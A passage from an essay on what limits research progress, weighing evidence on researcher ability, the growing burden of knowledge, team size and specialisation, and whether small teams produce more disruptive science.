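A defender of the reduction thesis can object that the scores measure knowledge, since Olympiad competitors train for years and learn a large stock of tricks. Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate innate ability from practice. They define talent as problem-solving capacity in the teenage years, whatever its source. The objection has some force, but thousands of other teenagers study the same tricks in books, with very different results. Few mathematicians would say that John von Neumann was quicker than his colleagues because he had read more.

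But ability alone was not enough. Competitors from low-income countries later published 34 per cent fewer papers than equally high scorers from rich countries, and received 56 per cent fewer citations. Something about where they grew up, or what they could afford to do next, kept them from making as much use of the same talent.

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024), the economists Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that ability also partly explains why research productivity has fallen. They report that the share of American workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people went to college. If the most able candidates were already in research, the newcomers would have lowered average ability without anyone becoming less able.

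Ekerdt and Wu estimate the fall in researchers' average ability from earnings. People who moved between research and other graduate jobs earned about 6 per cent less than those who stayed in research, but about 17 per cent more than those who stayed in other graduate jobs. This suggests that people on the margin of research are less able than the typical researcher. Researchers' earnings also became more unequal as the profession grew, as one would expect if it was taking in people of more varied ability. They infer that average ability fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. In a July 2026 revision, which extends the data to 2021, they estimate a fall of 52.6 per cent.

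The correction changes the estimate of φ, the exponent that measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. In the earlier worked example, the number of researchers grew by 3 per cent a year, ideas grew by 1 per cent, and φ was −2. A halving of average ability over sixty years is a fall of about 1.2 per cent a year, so effective research effort would have grown by only 1.8 per cent, and φ would be about −0.8. If ability then stops falling and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, ideas will eventually grow by 0.33 per cent a year under the old value of φ and 0.56 per cent under the new one. With their own data, Ekerdt and Wu find that the correction multiplies predicted long-run growth by 1.85. Ideas have still been getting harder to find, but less steeply than the number of researchers alone would imply.

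A figure like 52.6 per cent is uncertain, partly because it treats pay as a guide to ability. It also covers only the effect of who chose to enter research, so better schooling could have offset some of the loss. The model assumes everyone faced the same obstacles to college, but in 1960 women and Black Americans faced far more than white men did. Admitting more of them should have brought able people into research as well as marginal ones.

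Aptitude scores and patent citations are consistent with the earnings evidence. Scientists and engineers in a younger American cohort had lower and more varied aptitude scores than those in an older one, while other workers' scores did not shift this way. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the citation gap could also reflect inexperience or the burden of knowledge. Average ability probably fell, but the size of the fall is less certain.

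### Numbers and institutions

Edward Jenner published his smallpox vaccine in 1798, but people kept catching smallpox until 1977. Some of the delay came from missing knowledge, such as how to make a vaccine that survives tropical heat. But the final campaign also needed tens of thousands of people to go from village to village looking for cases, and governments willing to let them.

Rules can affect output even when the people and the land stay the same. Chinese farmers already knew how to grow more than they did under collective farming. From 1978 villages gradually switched to household farming, which let each household keep what it grew beyond a quota, and grain output rose by about a third in six years. Higher prices, more fertiliser and better seed account for some of this, but the economist Justin Yifu Lin attributed about half of the growth in crop output to the switch.

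### An engineer in 10,000 BC

Real cases never hold everything else constant, so imagined ones are useful. Suppose a modern engineer arrives alone in 10,000 BC. Within weeks she could persuade people to boil their water and dig latrines away from the stream. She would probably never build a steam engine, because she would need ore, charcoal and a furnace to make iron, and then a way to bore a straight cylinder.

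This proves less than it seems to, because one engineer has only a small part of modern knowledge and may never have smelted anything. Suppose instead that she had every manual ever written and the skill of every craftsman, and that the engine still took 10,000 days of work. Alone, she would need about 27 years, and she would have to feed herself while she worked. With a hundred equally skilled helpers, she would need about a hundred days. The helpers know nothing that she doesn't, so the difference comes entirely from the number of people working.

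Suppose today's population lost everything anyone has ever learned, including language, but kept its power stations and fermentation tanks. Capability would collapse within days, and many people would starve beside full warehouses. This is the strongest argument for the reduction thesis. Recovery could take a very long time, since people with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before any of them farmed.

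A country recovers more easily from losing its equipment than from losing its knowledge. The Second World War destroyed much of the housing and industry of Germany and Japan, yet by the end of the 1950s West Germany and Japan produced more per person than before the war. They had foreign aid, and more machinery had survived than one would guess from the ruins. But the main reason was surely that millions of people still knew how to run a modern economy.

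Finally, suppose two societies have the same library and differ only in that the members of one reason ten times as fast. The faster society is more capable from the first day, because some tasks have deadlines. A doctor who works out the right treatment in ten minutes may save a patient who would die if it took a hundred minutes.

After that, the libraries diverge too. Suppose a typical discovery takes the slow society eight months of thinking and four months of growing cultures and building apparatus. The fast society needs 0.8 months for the thinking and the same four months for the rest, so it makes discoveries 2.5 times as fast. A historian who arrived a century later would see that the more capable society had the bigger library, and might well conclude that knowledge made the difference, when faster thinking had made the library bigger. Much of the historical evidence for the reduction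 thesis has this weakness. Whatever speeds up discovery also leaves more knowledge behind, so it is easy to give the knowledge all the credit for what a society can do.

### Can the thesis absorb the exceptions?

A defender can reply that tools and institutions embody knowledge. Even ability can count as knowledge if, like Deutsch, we include the adaptations that evolution has built into genes.

Using "knowledge" this broadly makes the thesis true by definition and blurs distinctions people need. An engineer who already has every manual gains nothing from another copy but gains a great deal from another worker. If both count as more knowledge, the word no longer helps anyone decide what to get next.

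A narrower definition avoids this by counting as knowledge only what people can copy without using up the original. That includes the design of a brewery's tank but not the tank itself. A brewery that lost the drawings could keep working until something broke, but it would have to stop production the same afternoon if its tank were melted down. It needs the tank as well as the design, so the strong form of the thesis is false on this definition.

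Accumulated knowledge alone doesn't determine what people can do, and Deutsch's argument that the right knowledge can achieve whatever physics permits doesn't change that. When it is 10°C colder outside than in, physics permits a heat pump to deliver about 29 units of heat for each unit of electricity, but real ones deliver about four. Part of the gap exists because heat flows only from hotter to colder things, so the pump has to make its indoor coils hotter than the room and its outdoor coils colder than the air. Engineers know that much bigger coils would narrow the gap, but few customers want to pay for them or give up the space.

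Capability includes how cheaply a society can do something now. Deutsch could reply that with enough knowledge people would make big coils for almost nothing, and perhaps one day they would. But even a machine that could build anything it had instructions for would need raw materials, energy and time.

Only the weak form of the claim holds up: in the long run, knowledge is the hardest ingredient to replace, and the others tend to follow once it is there. The recovery of Germany and Japan supports this. But the Chinese farms show that decades can pass before the others follow, even when people know how to do better.

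### One main limit or many

If several things limit progress, it matters whether one of them dominates. The philosopher Magnus Vinding describes two opposing models. He starts by noting that "intelligence" can mean either an individual's cognitive abilities or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Sending a spacecraft to the Moon takes intelligence in both senses, but nobody could do it by thinking alone.

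In Vinding's first model, individual cognitive ability is by far the main driver of progress and the main limit on it. In the second, it is one of many limits of similar importance, such as energy, manufacturing and scientific instruments. Each generation of tools helps people make the next, so technology as a whole has been improving itself for centuries, though no single tool has.

The models differ most in what they imply will happen when machines think better than people. Under the first model, the main limit disappears and the economy might double in months or weeks, while under the second, the other limits remain and growth continues much as before.

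Vinding favours the second model. He points out that human brains have not grown in the past 20,000 years, and that some groups before then may have had brains 15 to 20 per cent larger than today's average. People's shared tools and culture changed instead. He adds that if combustion engines had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped until people had rebuilt them.

These arguments are weaker than they look. If ability stayed constant, it can't explain why capability rose, but it could still have been the tightest limit all along. A bakery with one oven can increase its output for years by hiring better bakers and buying better flour, but a second oven might still increase it more than those changes did. The vanishing engines show only that engines were necessary for growth, and the ability to reason was necessary too.

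The economist Robin Hanson offers a different reason to doubt the first model. In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that began in 2008, he argued that intelligence is closer to an average of how well a mind does at many tasks than to a single thing it can have more of. In his view, a capable mind has a large collection of specific tools, each useful for only some tasks, and it improves as it gains more and better ones. Since most innovations are small and help with only a few things, Hanson expects no single insight to make a mind better at everything.

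People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is a difficulty for this view. It suggests that some things improve mental ability generally, as good nutrition in childhood probably does. It doesn't prove that there is a single underlying faculty. Rich cities tend to have better hospitals and better roads, and nobody thinks that one hidden ingredient produces both.

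Yudkowsky thinks that general improvements are possible and powerful. He defines intelligence as the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in many different settings without using a lot of resources. His main evidence comes from evolution. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic layout, but only humans have made spear-throwers, let alone travelled to the Moon. If the returns to better cognition fell steeply, each step from early hominids to modern humans should have required vastly more evolutionary effort than the last, and that does not seem to have happened.

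Hanson attributes the same gap to cumulative culture, which took off once humans could learn from one another on a large scale. A human who grew up alone in a forest would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. But a chimpanzee raised among people still wouldn't learn to make their arrows, so at least some of the improvement in cognition must have come first, even if most of the benefit came through culture.

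The Olympiad results fit Yudkowsky's view better, because they suggest that modest differences in ability among very able people go with large differences in later achievement. But mathematics is nearly all thinking, and the same advantage might be worth much less to a biologist waiting for a lab culture to grow. The comparison with chimpanzees has a deeper problem, because brains, tools and culture all changed together over human prehistory. Neither man can point to a time when cognition improved greatly while everything else stayed the same.

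## How long it takes to reach the research frontier

However able people are, they are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. A machine can change hands in an afternoon, but every generation of researchers has to learn its skills from the beginning. Isaac Newton wrote in 1676 that he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, adds that people have to climb the giants first, and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth models.)

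Researchers can cope with this burden of knowledge by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or by mastering a narrower area, which makes them dependent on colleagues for the rest. Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who may have been the only person in the world who knew how.

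### Six facts about inventors

Jones looked for both responses in the 2.1 million patents the United States granted between 1975 and 1999. Because patents name their inventors, he could follow people from one invention to the next. He used age at first patent as a guide to when training ended. To measure specialization, he checked how often an inventor's next patent fell into a different one of 414 technological classes. For this measure he included only people who invented alone, since a specialist who joins different teams can seem to change fields while doing the same job. To measure a field's depth, he counted the earlier patents that a patent cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

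These measures give three trends over time and three comparisons between shallow and deep fields:

| | Over time | In deeper fields |
|---|---|---|
| Age at first invention | Up 0.66 years per decade | At most 0.1 years higher per standard deviation of depth |
| Chance that a lone inventor switches fields | Down about 6 per cent per decade | 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower per standard deviation of depth |
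| Inventors per patent | Up from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999 | About 0.15 higher at one standard deviation above average depth |

The trends over time are widespread. Jones divided technology into 36 categories and found that team size rose in all of them, the chance of switching fields fell in 34, and age at first invention rose in 29. The effects of depth are mostly modest, though some categories differ a lot. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet people typically made their first invention at about age 29 in both nuclear technology and furniture.

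The age data are the weakest part of the evidence. Patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones looked inventors up on a public-records website, which required a zip code. Patents include zip codes only when the inventors have not yet signed over their rights, usually to an employer. He found ages for 56,281 people, or 7.5 per cent of American inventors. Inventors still held the rights to 98 per cent of the patents he used to find them, compared with 22 per cent of American patents overall. The sample therefore leans heavily towards people who were working independently at the time.

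Jones reports that the age trend remains after adjustments for ownership and team size, and that organisations owned most of these inventors' other patents. This is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about people who spent their whole careers in corporate laboratories.

Jones's age limits may also help explain why average ages look so similar across categories. The data on inventors' names start in 1975, so an older inventor's first patent in the data may not be their first. Jones therefore counted only people who first appeared between ages 25 and 35, or between 23 and 33 when he compared those averages. This excludes anyone who first patented at 45, for example, and a ten-year window limits how much the averages can differ.

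### Why deep fields may not take longer to enter

Jones's model offers a reason why people might not start later even in fields with more to learn. He pictures the knowledge behind a technology as a circle. Each inventor learns part of the circle, and an invention needs a team whose members together cover all of it.

People entering research prefer fields with good opportunities and little to learn, but they avoid crowded ones, because inventors who work on the same problems often duplicate one another. If inventing drugs takes much more study than inventing toys, fewer people choose drugs. Those people have fewer rivals, so each makes more discoveries that nobody else has made. People keep adjusting their choices until both fields pay the same over a lifetime.

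Inventors also choose how much of the circle to learn. Broader knowledge gives them more ideas but costs more to acquire. Jones assumes that each 1 per cent increase in breadth raises output by a fixed percentage and the cost of education by a larger fixed percentage. Inventors then do best by spending a fixed share of their lifetime income on education. Since lifetime income is equal across fields, spending on education is too, and people in deeper fields end up with narrower knowledge.

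Suppose that everyone learns 12 units of knowledge, and that inventing a toy requires 12 units and inventing a drug requires 36. A toy inventor can work alone, while a drug inventor knows a third of what is required and needs two partners. A generation later, people are richer and learn 15 units, but toys now require 20 units and drugs 60. Toy inventors now need a partner, and drug teams grow from three people to four. Everyone studies longer than their parents did but covers a smaller share of their field.

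This simple example reproduces all six facts, which is impressive for one mechanism. However, the exact equality of education across fields depends on Jones's assumption about percentages. If breadth were especially valuable in deep fields, people there would probably study longer.

### What the burden does to growth

In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge lowers the long-run growth rate of ideas. With the symbols of the earlier growth formula, his result is:

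g = λn / (1 − φ + ms)

As before, n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. The new symbols are s, the percentage by which researchers' breadth shrinks when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and m, the percentage by which a researcher's output falls when breadth shrinks by 1 per cent. If breadth stays constant, s is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

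The burden therefore has the same effect on growth as a lower φ. An economist who estimates φ from research effort and growth alone can't tell whether good ideas are running out or researchers are becoming too narrow to find them. In the earlier example, researchers grew by 3 per cent a year and ideas by 1 per cent, so the bottom of the fraction had to equal 3. Suppose breadth shrinks by 0.6 per cent a year, as one might infer from the figures for field-switching, and m is 1. Narrowing then accounts for 0.6 of the 3, and φ is −1.4 instead of −2. If the narrowing stopped, growth would rise from 1 to 1.25 per cent. Jones does not estimate m, so the real effect could be much larger or smaller.

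The formula leaves out the years that people lose to longer training, although Jones includes them in a more complicated version. It also leaves out the time that working researchers spend keeping up with one another's work. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models this effect. In its model, adding researchers moves the frontier faster, but they then spend a larger share of their time learning what others have found. Knowledge therefore advances in proportion to the square root of the number of researchers, so a community a hundred times as large advances only ten times as fast. In the growth formula, this would correspond to a λ of one half.

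### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

Jones's trends fit the burden-of-knowledge explanation, but teams could also have grown because email and travel became cheaper, equipment became more expensive, or researchers began to list helpers as co-authors. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) looked for a case where a lot of knowledge arrived at once.

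For decades the Soviet government kept its mathematicians largely isolated from the world. They needed permission to publish abroad, and few foreigners could read what they published in Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended, and their results began to spread. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a colleague from the Soviet Union told him that scientists there had done a lot of work on such problems.

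Soviet mathematicians were much further ahead in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields where Soviets had published most relative to Americans, which included Fourier analysis, with the three where Soviets had published least, which included geometry. They used 133,497 papers from 1970 to 2010 and left out any with a Soviet author. After 1990, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 to 1.78 in the subfields where the Soviets were strong, and from 1.26 to 1.55 in the others. When they adjusted for each paper's subfield and year, teams grew about 8 per cent more in the subfields where the Soviets were strong. The gap between the two groups had been stable for the twenty years before 1990.

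Authors also became more specialized. The number of topics on which an author had published in the past five years fell by about 7 per cent more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in others. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same people over time, the difference was only about 1 per cent. Most of the change therefore seems to have come from different people publishing rather than from established mathematicians narrowing their work. This fits the burden of knowledge, since newcomers can still choose what to learn.

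But Soviet mathematicians also emigrated and competed for jobs. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive and more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing. Mathematicians under such pressure might collaborate more just to spread their risks.

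To test this, Agrawal and colleagues examined Japan, which had no documented influx of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams also grew about 7 per cent more in the Soviet-rich subfields. Foreigners publish in these journals too, but the effect was at least as large in the journals without an international ranking. The published version of the study, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports the effect in countries outside the United States. Competition may have contributed but is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

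The effect fell to about 5 per cent when Agrawal and colleagues compared the three most Soviet subfields with all 30 others. When they used the exact ranking of all 33 subfields, the effect was no longer statistically significant, although it was significant in the Japanese journals.

They estimate that new knowledge accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth of teams in the most affected subfields. The share may be smaller in sciences where expensive equipment also brings people together, and a sudden influx of knowledge may be harder to absorb than the same knowledge arriving gradually. Even so, this is the best evidence that more knowledge leads to larger teams and more specialized researchers. It doesn't show that training got longer or that discovery slowed.

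### Nobel laureates start later

In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) collected the ages at which 544 Nobel laureates and 286 notable inventors did their most important work. The average age rose by about six years over the twentieth century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth.

Part of the eight-year rise comes from an aging population rather than from training. When there are more fifty-year-olds, they make more of the great discoveries. Using census data for the Americans in his sample, Jones attributes about three of the eight years to this and the other five to lower output early in life. He estimates that these innovators typically became active at 23 in 1900 and at 31 in 2000, while productivity in middle age and later barely changed. The most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40.

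Laureates at the end of the century were also about four years older when they finished their doctorates than those at the start, which could explain roughly half of the delay. Training after the doctorate may explain some of the rest.

Jones calculates that a typical research worker in 2000 added only about 30 per cent as much to productivity growth as one in 1900. He estimates that starting later reduced researchers' lifetime output by 30 per cent, and describes this as nearly half of the decline. But if careers had not become shorter, a worker in 2000 would have added about 43 per cent as much as one in 1900, so most of the decline would have happened anyway.

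All these ages refer to when people did the work. The age at which they receive the prize has risen for another reason too, since the average wait grew from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s, according to *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?*

### Do new theories replace old ones?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects that progress often makes old knowledge unnecessary. Before Copernicus, astronomers spent years learning a system in which the planets moved on circles attached to other circles. Once Copernicus put the sun at the centre, newcomers could improve on his model without mastering the old one. Researchers can also use tools without understanding how to build them, as biologists do with electron microscopes and programmers do with chips.

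Copernicus is an imperfect example, because his model still had circles on circles, and Johannes Kepler, who replaced them with ellipses, relied on decades of measurements by Tycho Brahe. But early twentieth-century physics supports the objection well. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) studied 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine. The average age at which they did their prize-winning work rose between the period before 1905 and the period after 1985, from 37 to 50 in physics, from 36 to 46 in chemistry and from 38 to 45 in medicine. In physics, however, the average fell before it rose. The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work before they were 40 climbed from about 60 per cent in the early years to 78 per cent around 1934, then fell to 19 per cent by 2000.

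The young physicists appeared as quantum mechanics replaced much of the older theory. Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral exam at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism. Two years later he wrote one of the founding papers of quantum mechanics. In the same period, leading physics papers began to cite more recent work. Individual physicists also made this shift during their own careers, so it wasn't only because new people had entered the field.

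Part of the explanation is that physics became more theoretical. Laureates who were theorists were about 4.4 years younger than experimenters when they did their prize-winning work, and theory was especially common around 1933. But Jones and Weinberg find that ages fell and then rose among both theorists and experimenters. A new theory probably shortened the time a generation needed to reach the frontier, which then grew again as physicists built on the theory.

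Knowledge can also become easier to learn without anyone proving it wrong. In 1865 James Clerk Maxwell needed twenty equations to set out his theory of electricity and magnetism. Oliver Heaviside later rewrote them as four, and undergraduates now learn in a term what few physicists understood in 1870. Textbooks leave out the false starts, and a unifying theory can replace a long list of separate facts. What a newcomer must learn may therefore grow much more slowly than the stock of knowledge, or even shrink. This suggests that Jones's measure of depth is rough, because a patent can have thousands of ancestors that its inventor never needed to read.

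Recent studies suggest that newcomers' up-to-date knowledge can be an advantage. Esposito (2024), in *Knowledge Transmission Within and Across Age Groups of Inventors*, studied 56,700 inventors who had a collaborator die prematurely. Those who lost an early-career collaborator later produced 8.5 per cent fewer patents than those who lost a mid-career one. A summary in the UCLA Anderson Review suggests that younger inventors tend to know newer and more useful ideas, while some of what older inventors know has become obsolete.

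*Beginner's Charm* (2025) reports that scientific teams with a larger share of first-time authors produce more disruptive papers, regardless of team size. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on. A paper that cites little earlier work can score higher for that reason alone, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. Neither study shows that beginners could have reached the frontier with less training.

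Jones accepts the objection that a scientific revolution or better teaching could reduce the burden, but he offers a simple test of whether they have. The distance to the frontier is roughly the amount people learn divided by the breadth of what they end up knowing. If training grows by 10 per cent while breadth shrinks by 10 per cent, the distance has grown by about 22 per cent. If textbooks and better theories had kept up with new discoveries, longer training should have made people broader. Patent inventors instead seem to have become narrower as their training lengthened. The objection is right that knowledge doesn't have to become a burden, but it probably did in the late twentieth century.

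### Telling the burden from its rivals

That test works only if people spend their extra years learning things they need. Universities might instead require longer degrees than research demands, and students might stay on to impress employers. In that case, people who skipped the degree would make discoveries as young as ever, and a university could shorten its doctorates without harming its graduates' research. But inventors also seem to be starting later, even though nobody needs a degree to file a patent, which is evidence that unnecessary schooling isn't the whole explanation.

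Jones draws further evidence from the world wars. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war broke out finished the doctorate about two years later than others. He concludes that they had to make up the lost training. But they would have had to make up required training even if it was pointless, so the delay doesn't show how much of the training was useful.

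Tabarrok suspects academic institutions have got worse. Cautious funders may favour safe projects that need a lot of labour, and established researchers may award grants to one another as they age. These problems should affect subfields about equally if they share the same universities and funders, whereas the burden of knowledge should be greater in subfields where there is more to learn. The Soviet episode fits this second explanation better, since teams grew most in the subfields that gained the most new knowledge.

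The patent data are less clear. Teams grew in companies, in government and among independent inventors, so academic grants can't be the only cause. But teams grew by about 0.39 inventors per decade on patents owned by American companies and other private institutions, and by only 0.05 on patents the inventors still owned. If knowledge alone determined team size, independent inventors should have needed more partners too. They may have found partners harder to recruit, and Jones finds that specialization increased faster among them. Still, organizations seem to strongly influence how many people work on an invention, or at least how many are named on the patent.

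A third possibility is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. This should make both beginners and experienced researchers less productive, and it gives nobody an obvious reason to train longer. The laureates' later start therefore suggests that the burden of knowledge is the cause. But Jones's method only compares age groups with one another, so it would miss a decline that affected everyone equally, and good ideas could also be running out.

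The rise of quantum mechanics can't show whether long training or a lack of opportunities delays discoveries, because it gave physicists both less to learn and more to discover. A better test would be a new instrument that opens up problems without making old knowledge obsolete. If researchers then started making discoveries at younger ages, a lack of opportunities had probably been delaying them. If everyone made more discoveries but started no younger, training time would remain the more likely cause.

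Researchers could measure this more directly by recording how many months of study equally able students need, with the best teaching available, before they can reproduce a recent result in their field. They could repeat this every ten years with new results. If the burden of knowledge is growing, the time should increase. Longer degrees, worse funding or a shortage of good ideas would not change it much, and better textbooks or simpler theories would reduce it.

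## How specialists advance a field in teams

How long a newcomer needs also depends on who does the teaching and what equipment is ready. In 1911 Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate at Columbia University, drew the first map of the genes on a chromosome. He worked in Thomas Hunt Morgan's laboratory, where researchers bred fruit flies and looked for odd traits, such as white eyes instead of red. Flies often, but not always, inherited certain odd traits together. Morgan suspected that the genes for these traits lay on the same chromosome and sometimes got separated. Sturtevant realised that genes farther apart should get separated more often, so the laboratory's breeding records would show how far apart they were. He took the data home and worked out the map overnight.

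### Fast routes to a frontier

Sturtevant was gifted, but he also had to learn relatively little biology. He needed to understand how flies inherit a handful of traits, and he could ignore nearly all of anatomy, botany and medicine. Doctoral students similarly study one disease or one kind of crystal and take the rest of their field on trust. Having so little to learn is probably the main reason specialists can reach a frontier in a few years.

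He also learned from people who were already there. He could find out from Morgan what was puzzling the group that week, while someone who relied on journals might have waited a year or more. A supervisor can also tell a student what not to read and which experiments have already failed, since researchers seldom publish failures. An apprentice also picks up tacit skills, such as those the British laser builders could learn only from someone with a working laser.

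Finding a good problem can take longer than solving it, so a list of open problems saves time. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert set out 23 of them, and a young mathematician who solved one could be sure others would care. Many laboratory heads keep a similar list for their students. But people who share a list may duplicate one another's results.

Finally, the laboratory had already bred the strains of fly Sturtevant needed, and a new generation took less than two weeks. Morgan's group also sent flies to other laboratories for free, so people elsewhere could start from the same strains and compare their results directly. Shared methods also give researchers a common starting point and make their results easier to compare.

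These routes lead only to frontiers that somebody has already reached. They also leave each specialist able to do only part of most jobs.

### The microprocessor

In 1969 Busicom, a Japanese calculator company, asked Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, for a set of custom chips. Ted Hoff, an engineer at Intel, thought the design was too complicated. He proposed a general-purpose processor that would follow a program stored in memory, so the same chip could run a calculator or something else if given a different program. Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out the processor's architecture, which covers the instructions it can follow and how it exchanges data with memory.

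Someone still had to turn the architecture into circuits and fit about 2,300 transistors on a small piece of silicon in a way that a factory could reproduce. Intel needed Federico Faggin for this step, because he had helped develop a new way of making transistors that allowed smaller and faster circuits. Intel hired him in 1970 and had a working chip within about a year. Masatoshi Shima, a Busicom engineer who knew what the calculator had to do, helped with the design.

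Jones's suggestion that perhaps only Faggin could do this comes from the writer Michael Malone, who may exaggerate, since Texas Instruments also built a processor on a single chip in 1971. But Hoff and Mazor would have needed years to learn what Faggin knew, and Faggin could not have used his skill here without something to build. Because Hoff and Mazor knew exactly which skill they lacked, Intel knew whom to look for.

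### How large should a team be?

Dividing work more finely among specialists helps only up to a point. Adam Smith thought the main limit was the size of the market. The economists Becker and Murphy (1994) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of coordinating specialists is often a tighter limit.

In their model, a team of n people divides a job equally, so each person does 1/n of the tasks. Someone with fewer tasks gets more practice at each and has more reason to study it, as a surgeon does who operates every day. But people in larger teams also misunderstand one another more often. They have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of the reward, and any one of them can hold up the rest. Net output per member is:

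y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here B is what each member would produce if coordination were free, H is general knowledge, and C is the coordination cost per member. The best team size is where a slightly larger team would add as much to costs as to output:

∂B/∂n = ∂C/∂n

This gives the best size as long as a larger team is worthwhile at first and the gains then shrink relative to the costs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that B = 12√n and C = 2(n − 1):

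| Team size | Output per member before costs | Coordination cost per member | Net output per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| 9 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 16 | 48 | 30 | 18 |
| 25 | 60 | 48 | 12 |

The best team size is nine. Adding a ninth member raises output per person by 2.06 and the output lost to coordination by 2, while adding a tenth would raise output per person by only 1.95. In a team of 25, each person is five times as productive as someone working alone, but coordination uses up the whole gain.

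How narrowly people specialise depends on the job. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take their child from one doctor to the next. Childhood cancer does have specialists, because treating it takes so much knowledge. A historian who studied only two or three years would know them very well but would constantly have to ask colleagues what happened before and after. Sometimes it is easier for one person to learn two subjects than for two specialists to work together. Becker and Murphy note that joint degrees are more common in law and economics than in medicine and economics, because a medical degree takes a much larger investment than a law degree.

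They also argue that general knowledge makes specialised study more rewarding, so the best team size increases as knowledge grows. At most about 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with more than 75 per cent of American physicians in the late twentieth. In the illustration, if more knowledge raises B to 16√n, the best size rises from nine to 16. But it also rises to 16 if knowledge stays the same and easier communication cuts C to 1.5(n − 1). Larger teams are therefore weak evidence of a growing burden of knowledge unless other evidence rules out easier communication as the cause, as the comparison between fields of mathematics partly did.

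The model assumes that teams end up at the most efficient size. Competing companies may come close to this, but research groups often form around grants and personal contacts, so they could easily be too large or too small.

### The rise of teams

Research teams have grown. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000, and teams grew in 170 of the 171 subfields. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because teamwork also spread in fields that need little of it. Social scientists wrote 17.5 per cent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 per cent in 2000, and over a similar period the share in mathematics rose from 19 to 57 per cent. In the arts and humanities, more than 90 per cent of papers still had a single author.

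Papers by teams also receive more citations. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, a solo paper was more likely than a team paper to be among the most cited. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Self-citation explains only a little of the gap.

This doesn't prove that working in a team makes research better. Teams may attract more capable people and better-funded problems, and several authors have more colleagues who will hear about their paper than one author does. The advantage also disappears if we count output per member, as Becker and Murphy do. The average team paper in 2000 had at least 3.5 authors and 2.1 times the citations of a solo paper, so it had fewer citations per author. But each author may have spent less time on it than a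 solo author would.

### Do small teams make the more original discoveries?

Citation counts also don't show whether a paper started a new line of research or finished an old one. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compares two physics papers that received similar numbers of citations. One introduced a simple model of how systems such as sandpiles reach the point where avalanches start. Most researchers who used the model cited that paper but not the work it drew on. The other reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted some seventy years earlier, and researchers almost always cited it together with Bose's and Einstein's papers.

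The disruption index, which also underlies the finding about beginners' papers, turns this difference into a number:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite the references but not the paper. The index runs from −1 to 1. The sandpile paper scores 0.86 and the condensate paper −0.58.

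Wu and colleagues applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, and found that scores fell as teams grew. About 8.6 per cent of solo papers were among the most disruptive 5 per cent of all papers, compared with 1.4 per cent of papers by ten people. The same researchers also scored lower when they worked in larger teams, so differences between the people in small and large teams don't fully explain the pattern. Small teams more often built on old and unpopular work, while large teams built on recent successes. Wu and colleagues conclude that science needs both small and large teams.

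The main criticism, as with the beginners' papers, is that the score depends on the number of references. Suppose a new paper has one reference, and ten later papers cite the new paper. Two of the ten also cite the reference, and twenty other papers cite only the reference. The score is (8 − 2)/30, or 0.2. If the new paper had twenty references instead, more of the ten would cite at least one of them, say six. Perhaps 400 other papers would cite at least one of the references but not the new paper. The score would then be (4 − 6)/410, or about −0.005, though the discovery could be the same. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so their papers would score lower even if the work were just as original.

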